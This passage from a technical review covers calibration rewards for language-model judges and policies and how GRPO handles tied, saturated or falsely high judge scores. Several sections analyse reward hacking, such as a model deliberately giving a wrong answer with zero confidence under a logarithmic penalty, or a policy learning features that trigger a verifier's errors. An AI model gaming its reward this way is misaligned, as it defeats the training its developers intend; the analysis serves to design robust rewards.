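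Ma and colleagues had less success. Their classifier used only statistics of the token probabilities. On AIME24, it lowered the calibration error only from 0.370 to 0.363, and AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.642. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had too little information. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an external estimator for the same base model after similar training. On mathematics, the estimator reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's stated confidence.

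### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, it earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's probability as its confidence.

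A logarithmic penalty would also make q = p optimal, but it can pay for wrong answers. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct. It could also write something certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0:

| Choice | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Wrong answer on purpose, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

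Under the logarithmic version, the wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Counting correctness five times as heavily lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a penalty avoids the problem if the difference between its values for correct and incorrect answers is bounded and the correctness term has enough weight.

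A judge that scores someone else's answer cannot use this trick, because the answer is already written. This fixes p, and the judge can only choose q. Reporting 0 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would risk an infinite penalty. The logarithm is therefore safe for such a judge if scores are limited to keep the penalty finite, as in Garg and colleagues' verifier.

The trick can work again if the judge chooses a verdict and then states its confidence in that verdict. It does not work with two possible verdicts, because the uncertainty is the same for both and the correctness term favours the likelier one. With a third verdict, it can work under the logarithmic version. If A is better with a probability of 55%, B with 45%, and a tie is impossible, then "A" with a confidence of 0.55 has an expected reward of −0.14, while "tie" with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0. The trick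 does not work under the Brier version. A model that both writes and grades answers, like those in the previous section, could also use the trick if its reward combined the two roles in this way.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

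| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

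RLCR greatly improved calibration in every row, but its errors of 0.21 and 0.25 on unfamiliar data are still large. The reward contributed more than the written analysis of uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, while a model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.34 even when it wrote one.

### The cost in accuracy

Other researchers found larger losses of accuracy with RLCR. In this table, the first three rows show Lee and Lee's averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows Ma and colleagues' average over five.

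| Model | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Only the Llama model lost much accuracy, and its calibration also improved the least. Ma and colleagues emphasise a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24, but that test has only 30 problems, and accuracy rose from 88.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500, which has 500. Asking for a confidence may also cause part of the apparent loss in accuracy. Their GRPO model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence.

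Ma and colleagues trace the trade-off to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of the responses it is most confident in. Those responses tend to be correct, so accuracy falls. Their method, DCPO, avoids this by giving the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage based on correctness and giving the tokens that state the confidence a separate advantage based on calibration. It reached an accuracy of 60.8% with a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, the figures were 57.3% and 0.258.

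DCPO also changes the confidence target to a weighted mix of the answer's own label (0 or 1) and the share of the group's answers that are correct. The penalty is the absolute error, which favours a confidence of 0 or 1 when every target is 0 or 1. The mix reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, the two parts of the mix have equal weight, and the model cannot distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. The targets are 0.625 for the correct attempts and 0.125 for the others, so a confidence of 0.125 gives the lowest average penalty, although the calibrated value is 0.25.

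Lee and Lee tried another addition, in which the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. It loses reward if its confidence in its reasoning differs from its confidence in a correct answer, or if its confidence in its reasoning is high when the answer is wrong. For the three models in the first rows of the table, accuracy rose to 56.5%, 66.1% and 56.7%, and calibration error fell to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.25.

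These drawbacks arise because one model both answers and rates itself. Rewarding a separate judge for calibrated scores does not change how the answers are written, so it does not weaken the policy. The judge could lose discrimination, but a result on a related kind of model suggests that this is not inevitable. *SanSi* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training for a model that chooses between options. Reinforcement learning had the lower calibration error in all three runs (0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079), while its accuracy was 0.3 points higher in one run and 0.9 and 0.3 points lower in the others. Judges could use the same simple reward.

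### Subtracting the stated probability

In *SanSi*, the model assigns a probability to each option and samples one of them. Its reward is c − p, where c is 1 if the sampled option is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave that option. The reward for a correct choice therefore shrinks as p rises, while the penalty for a wrong one grows.

Suppose a verifier gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 for answers that are correct 70% of the time. It earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average when it samples "correct" and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 when it samples "incorrect". Training therefore lowers the probability of "correct" until it reaches 0.7, where both verdicts earn 0 on average. With the basic 0/1 reward, the two verdicts would earn 0.7 and 0.3 on average regardless of the stated probability, so training would keep raising the probability of "correct".

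The expected update has a simple form, which Antunes and colleagues derive. If option a has probability p(a) and c(a) marks whether it is correct, then

Σ p(a)·(c(a) − p(a))·∇log p(a) = Σ (c(a) − p(a))·∇p(a) = −½·∇ Σ (p(a) − c(a))²

The sum on the right is the Brier score over all options, so the average update lowers it at half the rate of direct gradient descent. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G samples only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G.

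Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove all the benefit of the c − p reward for a verifier that gives a bare verdict. All the samples for one answer come from the same pair of probabilities, so a group contains at most two different rewards. As in the earlier example with two samples, the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between them, so the update is identical to the one for the 0/1 reward.

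Using the Brier score directly as the reward for sampled options can make accuracy collapse. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) tried this in a preliminary run. Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1% on a five-level sentiment test, which is below guessing, and from 50.5% to 4.4% on a second test. A likely reason is that a wrong option with a probability near 0 has an almost perfect Brier score, so the model can maximize its reward by choosing options it rates as almost certainly wrong. In the same set-up, the c − p reward and the plain 0/1 reward both avoided the collapse, with accuracies of about 62% on the sentiment test.

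If the label is known and the probabilities are available, a developer can compute the Brier score and its gradient exactly instead of sampling. Antunes and colleagues do this because it has the same optimum without the sampling noise. They recommend the sampled reward when only the outcome of the chosen option is known, as when a letter goes to one department and nobody learns whether another would have been right. In *StartLux-Decision*, directly optimizing a probability score lowered the calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points, while sampled policy gradients did not improve calibration.

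The labels used to train a judge usually determine whether each possible verdict is correct, so the direct method suits judges that answer without reasoning. For a judge that reasons first, a direct loss on the verdict can train the final probabilities, but it does not identify which reasoning would have led to better probabilities. Reinforcement learning is still useful for training the reasoning.

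### Grading the strength of a preference

The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* does reason first. It then gives each of two answers a score for helpfulness and a ranking that must favour one of them and states how strongly. Its developers started from a 26-billion-parameter model and trained it on 262,834 examples, with each pair shown in both orders. The reward has several parts:

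- 4 points if the ranking favours the right answer
- a penalty that grows with the errors in the ranking and in the two helpfulness scores
- a deduction of 0.5 if the scores and the ranking contradict each other
- −8 in total if the software cannot read the verdict

The reward for a readable verdict is between −6 and 4 before an adjustment that compares the distribution of rankings in the batch with that of the labels. This adjustment produced the closer match described above.

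The penalty for errors uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For the ranking, it becomes linear above 1.5 points. If the ranking and both scores are each off by one point, the penalty is 1.2, and a judge that favours the right answer gets a reward of 2.8. If the ranking is off by three points and the scores are exact, the penalty is 4.05, and the same judge gets −0.05.

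The penalty matters because in 78% of groups, all of the judge's attempts favoured the same answer. If the reward depended only on favouring the right answer, the judge would learn nothing from these groups. With the penalty, attempts closer to the labelled strength of preference still get a higher reward.

The developers removed the division by the standard deviation for the same reason. Suppose one group contains two attempts that favour opposite sides, with rewards 4 points apart, and another contains two attempts that favour the same side, with rewards 0.1 apart. Without the division, the advantages are ±2 and ±0.05, so choosing the right side affects the update much more than fine adjustments do. With the division, they are ±1 in both groups. In a related training run for a policy, the same developers kept the division but never let the divisor fall below 0.05. This is a milder way to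 stop tiny differences from producing full-sized updates.

The Huber loss does not guarantee calibrated rankings. The best ranking is the mean of the labels for similar pairs when those labels lie close together, as with squared error, but it moves towards their median when they lie far apart. The bonus for choosing the right side also pushes rankings away from the middle, because a judge must favour one answer to earn it. Rankings are still much more graded than under a pure 0/1 reward, since overstating a weak preference lowers the reward.

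The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. However, another model supplied the preference labels for the Indian languages, and the developers did not check the judge against human preferences in these languages. The strength of its preferences may therefore be closer to the labelling model's than to people's.

### When the policy's answers change

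A judge that is calibrated on a fixed test set may lose its calibration once a policy starts to learn from it, because the policy's answers change. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration throughout policy training. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer that gives a probability for each option. Given a problem and a solution, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They average this probability over both orders of the options and apply Platt scaling, with its two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models. They do not describe the judge as trained by reinforcement learning.

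The frozen judge then supplied the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, which trained for 100 steps with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same underlying model as an ordinary judge. They read its token probabilities for the two options and applied the same averaging and scaling. Each judge scored 25,600 answers during its run.

| | New output layer | Ordinary token probabilities |
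|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy started at 72.2%. It reached 76.9% with rewards from the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards, so the calibrated judge was about as useful as the answer key. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Better calibration clearly improved the reward by the usual measures, but it was not shown to improve the policy.

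The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed nearly constant, which is good evidence that calibration can survive policy training under favourable conditions. Here, the judge was far larger than the policy, the run was short, and there was only one run for each reward. In the image-generator experiments described in the previous section, a frozen judge's agreement with outside judges fell sharply as the generator changed.

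Harder problems also worsened the judge's calibration. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The AUROC was still 0.89, so the judge ranked answers well even though it overestimated how likely they were to be correct. Of the solutions used to fit the scaling, 36% had been correct. The judge gave slightly low probabilities on the full training set, where the policy got more than 36% right, and overly high ones on the hard problems, where it got less than 36% right. This pattern would be expected if the judge's scores partly reflected the mix of answers it was calibrated on.

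The scaling fitted on mathematics carried over to other subjects unevenly. The table gives the calibration error before and after applying it.

| Subject | New output layer | Ordinary token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
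| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

For ordinary token probabilities, the correction made calibration worse in all four subjects, so scaling fitted on one subject can worsen calibration in another. Refitting it on 100 labelled answers lowered the new layer's error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest the same step for hard mathematics problems but have not tested it. Since the policy's accuracy changes during training, a developer might have to label a small sample of its current answers periodically and refit the two numbers. This would correct the level of the scores, but if the policy found wrong answers that the judge scores as highly as correct ones, the developer would have to change the judge itself.

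## How ties and saturated scores remove the policy's learning signal

GRPO trains a policy on the differences between the judge's scores for a group of answers to the same prompt. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm because the differences stay the same, but if every answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing about that prompt. In most groups, only some answers tie, and the effect depends on which ones tie and how GRPO uses the remaining differences.

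### Three groups of scores

| Judge's scores | Tied pairs | Advantages, mean subtracted | Advantages, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers at 0.8 | 28 of 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Six at 0.8, one at 0.6, one at 0 | 15 of 28 | +0.125, −0.075, −0.675 | +0.47, −0.28, −2.56 |
| Three at 0.90, one at 0.91 | 3 of 6 | −0.0025, +0.0075 | −0.58, +1.73 |

In the first group, the developer spends compute generating and judging eight answers, but the scores don't update the policy. If training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, any update from this prompt comes only from that penalty.

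The second group, used earlier to illustrate the tie rate, still pushes the policy strongly away from the worthless answer. Suppose accurate scores for the six tied answers would be 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Those scores would give the best of the six an advantage of +0.84 and the weakest +0.09, whereas the tie gives them all +0.47. The tied scores nevertheless preserve 96% of the variance in quality within the group, because the worthless answer accounts for most of it. Without that answer, they preserve only 58%. Ties therefore remove more of the learning signal when a policy's answers are all of similar quality, as they may be late in training.

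In the third group, a gap of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.7 would. When one answer outscores G − 1 tied answers, its advantage is √(G − 1) and each of theirs is −1/√(G − 1), however small the gap. Judge noise can therefore cause full-sized updates. If four answers are equally good and the judge gives each one 0.90 nine times out of ten and 0.91 otherwise, GRPO will magnify a score difference in 34% of such groups.

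Random noise of this kind makes each update less reliable but averages out over many groups, while a consistent bias in the judge accumulates. If the judge gives 0.01 more to otherwise equal answers that end with a summary, the policy is pushed towards summaries as strongly as it would be towards fixing an error worth 0.7. As scores cluster near the top of the scale, groups whose scores differ only this slightly become more common, and the judge's minor preferences can determine more of what the policy learns.

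The remedies described earlier for judge training also work here. Setting a minimum of 0.05 for the divisor reduces the largest advantage in the third group from 1.73 to 0.15, and removing the division reduces it to 0.0075.

Rescaling the scores before computing advantages can make the problem worse. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for virtual try-on, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment. They measure each score's distance from the group's median, divide it by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation), and map the result to a value between 0.05 and 1. If more than half of the scores tie, the typical distance is zero, and the formula moves every other score to one end of the range or the other. In the second group above, the scores of 0.6 and 0 would both become 0.05, and the advantage of the answer that scored 0.6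 would fall from −0.28 to −1.73.

Such ties are probably uncommon in that project because its judge averages five decimal scores. The rescaling helped slightly there, lowering a weighted count of visible errors from 5.26 to 5.20 per image on one half of the test set. Rescaling would be riskier with a short checklist.

### When the judge's score is constant

A judge's score is often only one part of the policy's reward. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner that writes reasoning for a second, frozen model, the executor, which turns the reasoning into a program or an answer. The planner's reward is

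reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the executor's output passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. In the main experiments, each rate is estimated from three attempts.

They prove a lemma about what happens when the quality score is the same value c for every sample in a group. Let q be the executor's true success rate with a given piece of reasoning and q₀ its rate without any. The expected reward is then

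0.5·(1 + c)·q − 0.5·c·q₀

The second term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The first term is q times a positive constant, which disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The judge therefore adds nothing to the ranking that success alone would give. This is true for any constant score, whether the judge always gives 0.2 or always gives 1.

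A prompted judge came close to this case. When Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score quality, it gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. With the resulting planner, the executor solved 51.5% of the problems on four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% after training on success alone and 54.9% with a quality scorer trained for the task. The first two figures differ by about nine problems in 1,200, which fits the lemma. The reward with the saturated judge also drew on several extra attempts by the executor. This should have made it less noisy than a single test result, but it brought no visible benefit.

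The trained scorer learned from sets of reasoning for the same problem. Each set had one sound version and several with deliberate errors. Part of the training objective was to score the sound version higher than the flawed ones, the kind of comparison that matters within a GRPO group. On new mathematics problems, a scorer of this type gave sound reasoning an average score of 0.93 and flawed reasoning an average of 0.27.

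A judge that breaks ties helps only if the answers it prefers are better. When the researchers added the trained scorer's output to the reward without multiplying it by the uplift, the result fell to 51.5%, the same as with the saturated judge. This probably happened because of problems that the executor solves with or without help. Success ties on these problems, so the added quality score alone decides the ranking, and the division turns even slight differences into full-sized advantages. Multiplying the score by the uplift, which is zero on these problems, prevents this.

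### Scores near the ceiling

Saturation can come from the judge's instructions. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for lessons, and a prompted judge that grades the pages out of 5. The judge's original prompts did not describe what an ordinary or a good page looks like. On 500 pages from an untrained 27-billion-parameter model, the average score for scientific correctness was 4.88, and 91% of the pages got full marks. Two pages chosen at random would therefore tie on scientific correctness at least 83% of the time.

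After the developers rewrote the prompts to describe each grade, the average fell to 3.54 and only 3% of the pages still got a 5. However, 65% got a 4 or a 5, so about 62% got a 4. The scores were less tightly clustered than before, but if the judge gives whole numbers, two random pages would still tie about 40–50% of the time.

Lower scores are not better in themselves, so the developers also compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 128 pages. The rank correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not have changed the correlation, so the new prompts evidently helped the judge tell pages apart. These results do not isolate the effect of the new prompts on a trained policy.

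For slides, the same developers add random jitter of up to 0.03 to the advantages, so that identical judge scores do not reduce the gradient to zero. This keeps the policy updating but adds no information, because the jitter is as likely to favour the worse slide as the better one. The jitter is small compared with ordinary advantages, which are typically around 1. Adding it to the scores instead would be more harmful, because normalization would enlarge it to the size of ordinary advantages whenever a group's scores were tied.

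The prompts given to the policy can also make scores converge. In one run, *CogEvol* took all the slide descriptions from a single source to reduce noise. The descriptions were so alike in style that the eight slides for each description got similar scores. Within 200 steps, the policy was worse than before reinforcement learning. Restoring several sources and removing short descriptions fixed the problem.

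The developers attribute the failure to advantages that approached zero. But zero advantages would leave the policy unchanged, and their KL penalty would also hold it near its starting point. Scores that were close but not identical would better explain a decline, because noise would then drive the updates, as in the third group above.

A policy can end up passing every item on a checklist. In one of the virtual try-on runs, GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist for each prompt and marked every item as passed or failed. The reward peaked at about step 40, when only 3% of the items failed. By step 60, 15% failed and the reward was falling.

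Suppose a checklist has 37 equally weighted items, the length of one that Ikezogwo and colleagues describe, and each item fails independently 3% of the time. About a third of the images would then pass every item, and 29% of pairs would tie. At a 15% failure rate, only 13% of pairs would tie, and the spread of the scores would be twice as large.

The images were still far from perfect when the checklist scores were nearly saturated. In a separate evaluation with GPT-5, the weighted count of visible errors per image fell from 6.0 before the run to 5.1 at step 40, then rose to 5.6 by step 60. Saturation probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because a run with a different reward, based on scores for five aspects of the image, also got worse after step 40, going from 4.8 errors to 5.3.

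The researchers count 19 of the 37 items as general checks that every image passes, such as whether limbs appear twice, and argue that these dilute the reward. This should matter less than it seems under standard GRPO. Items that every image passes raise all the scores and shrink the gaps between them by a common factor, but GRPO removes both effects by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. These items still cause harm if the developer omits the division or adds other reward terms, or if the judge sometimes mistakenly fails an image on one of them.

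One component of a reward can saturate while the total still varies. The five-aspect reward includes a preservation score for leaving the person and the background unchanged. Before training, this score already averaged 0.91, and its standard deviation within groups was only 0.06–0.07, compared with 0.10–0.17 for the garment transfer score. Since the reward is a plain average of the five scores, the preservation score had much less influence on the advantages. Training closed 22% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 39% for garment transfer. Giving the preservation score more weight would increase its influence, but would also amplify any noise in it.

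Developers can also widen the spread of scores by choosing which answers to train on. In the try-on experiments, the model generated 12 images per prompt, and training used only the best four and the worst four. Compared with using all 12, this lowered the error count from 5.27 to 5.20 when the reference photo showed someone wearing the garment, but raised it from 4.80 to 5.31 when the garment lay flat. This method is therefore unreliable, and it cannot help when all the scores are equal.

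### Ratings compared with true-or-false verdicts

If ties remove information, a finer scale should lead to better policies. Zhang and colleagues tested this most directly by training two small policies on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a checklist, and one of two prompted judges assessed eight answers per question. Depending on the condition, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets.

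Ratings gave a lower tie rate than true-or-false verdicts in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and a smaller share of uniform groups in seven of them. The table shows the policies' average test scores in per cent, first with verdicts and then with ratings.

| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged by Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 → 13.9 | 26.6 → 25.5 | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 33.3 |
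| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged by GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 → 16.4 | 28.0 → 28.5 | 38.3 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judged by Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 → 25.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 51.6 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judged by GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 → 26.9 | 32.1 → 32.6 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 52.2 → 52.0 |

Ratings gave the higher score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Nine of the differences were smaller than one point, and only five exceeded the combined standard deviations of the repeated runs, four of them in favour of ratings. The overall count is weak evidence, because ratings would come out ahead in at least ten of 16 comparisons 23% of the time if each outcome were a coin toss. The results were more consistent when the stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, was the judge, with ratings scoring higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also scored higher in three of four comparisons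 with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

With true-or-false verdicts, 26–38% of pairs tied early in training, but only 3–8% of groups were uniform. More than 90% of groups therefore already gave the policy a learning signal, which left little for ratings to fix.

Measured against three stronger models, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, but more accurate in three of four with the smaller judge. These figures are hard to compare because a rating that is off by one point counts as 90% correct, while a verdict is either right or wrong. This partial credit may also explain why ratings appeared more stable when the judge repeated its assessment. In seven of eight settings, the judge's written explanation supported its true-or-false verdict more often than its rating.

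Other experiments in the study show that the tie rate is a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn. By default, the judge assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an explanation before each verdict. Zhang and colleagues also tried verdicts without explanations, and had the judge assess all the criteria in one response. The table shows the settings in which ties increased most. The two test scores are for HealthBench and RaR-Medicine in the first row, and for ResearchQA and RaR-Science in the others.

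| Change | Policy and judge | Tie rate | Uniform groups | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | 35% → 69% | 6% → 39% | 26.1 → 26.2 | 32.1 → 32.3 |
| All criteria at once | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 57% | 5% → 25% | 37.1 → 33.2 | 30.2 → 30.6 |
| All criteria at once | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 26% → 64% | 3% → 34% | 55.8 → 54.7 | 51.6 → 49.4 |

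In the first row, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups became useless, yet the policy learned just as well. Scores fell in three of the four tests in the other rows, but ties may not be the cause. Assessing all the criteria at once also made the small judge more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first half of the list, so its verdicts became less accurate and less varied. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, while the test scores are averages over several complete runs.

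The clearest case of policies improving despite more ties came from changing the order of the judge's output. When the small judge gave its verdict before its explanation, ties became more common in all four settings, rising from 38% to 46% in one of them. Yet the trained policies scored higher on all eight tests, by an average of 1.8 points, which is more than the gain from ratings. The researchers suggest that writing the explanation first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. Avoiding those errors apparently helped the policies more than the extra ties hurt them.

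Both judges in these experiments were prompted general-purpose models. The results show how the format of a score affects a policy, but not whether training the judge with reinforcement learning would make its ties more or less harmful.

### When coarse scores help

A wide spread of scores doesn't help the policy learn if the spread is mostly noise. Ikezogwo and colleagues also tested a reward for which the judge listed every error in an image and a program converted the weighted count into a score. In one group of eight similar images, the counts ranged from 0 to 17. The image with no listed errors got a perfect score although it lacked the garment's long sleeves, and a better image got 0.87. After training on this reward, the policy's errors per image went from 6.02 to 6.03 with flat garments and from 5.49 to 5.72 with worn ones. When the judge instead counted errors without listing them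 and gave only a score for each aspect, the figures after training were 5.31 and 5.20.

Some developers make scores coarser on purpose. One team, training a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports, first had a judge rate each criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category. The team therefore counted a desirable criterion as met only if the report fully satisfied it, and an undesirable feature as present even if it applied only partially. This made the reward more consistent and was also meant to stop the model from getting credit for mediocre work.

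Merging two categories removes some disagreements and magnifies others. For a desirable criterion, the effect depends on where the judge wavers:

| The judge wavers between | Change in the graded reward | Change in the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Partially" and "not satisfied" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Fully" and "partially satisfied" | 0.5 | 1 |

The change therefore reduces noise only if most disagreements are of the first kind. Low agreement about the middle category does not show which kind is more common. The team reports agreement between graders but no comparison of agents trained on the two rewards.

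The argument about credit for mediocre work is stronger. Suppose one report fully satisfies five of ten criteria and ignores the rest, while another partially satisfies all ten. The graded reward gives both reports 5 points, whereas the binary reward gives them 5 and 0. Coarser verdicts on the criteria can thus break a tie in the total. Whether the first report deserves the higher score depends on whether partial work has any value to the user.

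*CogEvol* applies the same reasoning to interactive pages. A page that does not respond to input gets a reward of zero, however good it looks. In the comparison with human ratings, the rater gave some credit to 13 of the 18 such pages, although the average was only 0.32 out of 5. The developers accept this disagreement because partial credit would encourage the policy to produce attractive pages that do not work.

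A binary criterion is useful only if the policy meets it in some attempts and not in others. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that eight answers include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If each of eight answers independently has probability p of meeting a binary criterion, the chance that the criterion separates at least two of them is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.9 and 15% for p = 0.98 or p = 0.02. A long checklist makes up for much of this lost signal. With 20 independent criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time, about 11 will separate at least two of the eight answers, so the total is still a graded score even though each verdict is binary.

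A single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer leaves no other scores to separate tied answers. Graded credit is also more useful early in training, when the policy often partly meets a criterion but almost never fully meets it. At a success rate of 2%, a binary reward would give every answer the same score on that criterion in about 85% of groups of eight, while a graded reward could still favour the answers that came closer.

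The research agent's developers trained it with PPO, which makes ties less damaging. Identical scores still produce an update if they differ from PPO's learned estimate of the reward. But if the judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the estimate soon matches that score, and the signal disappears under PPO too.

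## How policies learn from a judge's confident errors

Tied scores give the policy no signal about which answer is better, but a top score for a wrong answer gives that answer a large positive advantage, so GRPO makes similar answers more likely. If the judge gives those high scores too, later training steps reinforce them again.

### One false acceptance in a group of eight

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a question. Two are correct and score 0.8, and five are wrong and score 0.2. The eighth is also wrong, but the judge misses the mistake. The table shows the advantages if the judge gives this answer 1.0 and if it gives it 0.6.

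| | Score 1.0, mean subtracted | Score 1.0, also divided | Score 0.6, mean subtracted | Score 0.6, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely accepted answer | +0.55 | +1.68 | +0.20 | +0.76 |
| Each correct answer | +0.35 | +1.07 | +0.40 | +1.51 |
| Each other wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.20 | −0.76 |

The false acceptance, if scored 1.0, gets a larger advantage than either correct answer and accounts for 44% of the group's positive advantage. If scored 0.6, it accounts for 20%. If the judge keeps scoring each kind of answer the same way, a policy maximizes its reward by repeating the mistake when the mistake scores 1.0, and by answering correctly when it scores 0.6.

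A score of 0.6 still does some harm, because it is above the group's mean of 0.4. The answer's advantage would be negative only if the judge scored it below 0.37, the average of the other seven.

In some groups, a moderate error is as harmful as an extreme one. If the other seven answers are all wrong and all score 0.2, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the false acceptance an advantage of +2.65 whether the error is moderate or extreme. The size of the error also makes no difference if the developer rounds scores above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. The false acceptance then gets +1.29 at either score, the same as the correct answers.

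*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which scoring errors matter in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. A wrong score below the policy's average reward usually does little harm, unless it belongs to one of the best answers. An error on an answer the policy almost never gives also has little effect over a limited amount of training. But a moderate score for a mediocre answer can stall learning for a long time if the policy gives that answer more often than the best one. Scoring such an answer too low can therefore speed up learning. Deliberate partial credit carries the same risk of stalling when the policy is much more likely to be partly right than fully right.

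### Errors the policy can trigger

Random errors mostly just slow learning down, because correct answers still earn more on average as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though correct answers still earned more on average. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty holds the policy back.

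When an error is tied to a feature of the answer, however, the policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a verifier that was otherwise always right, and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic.

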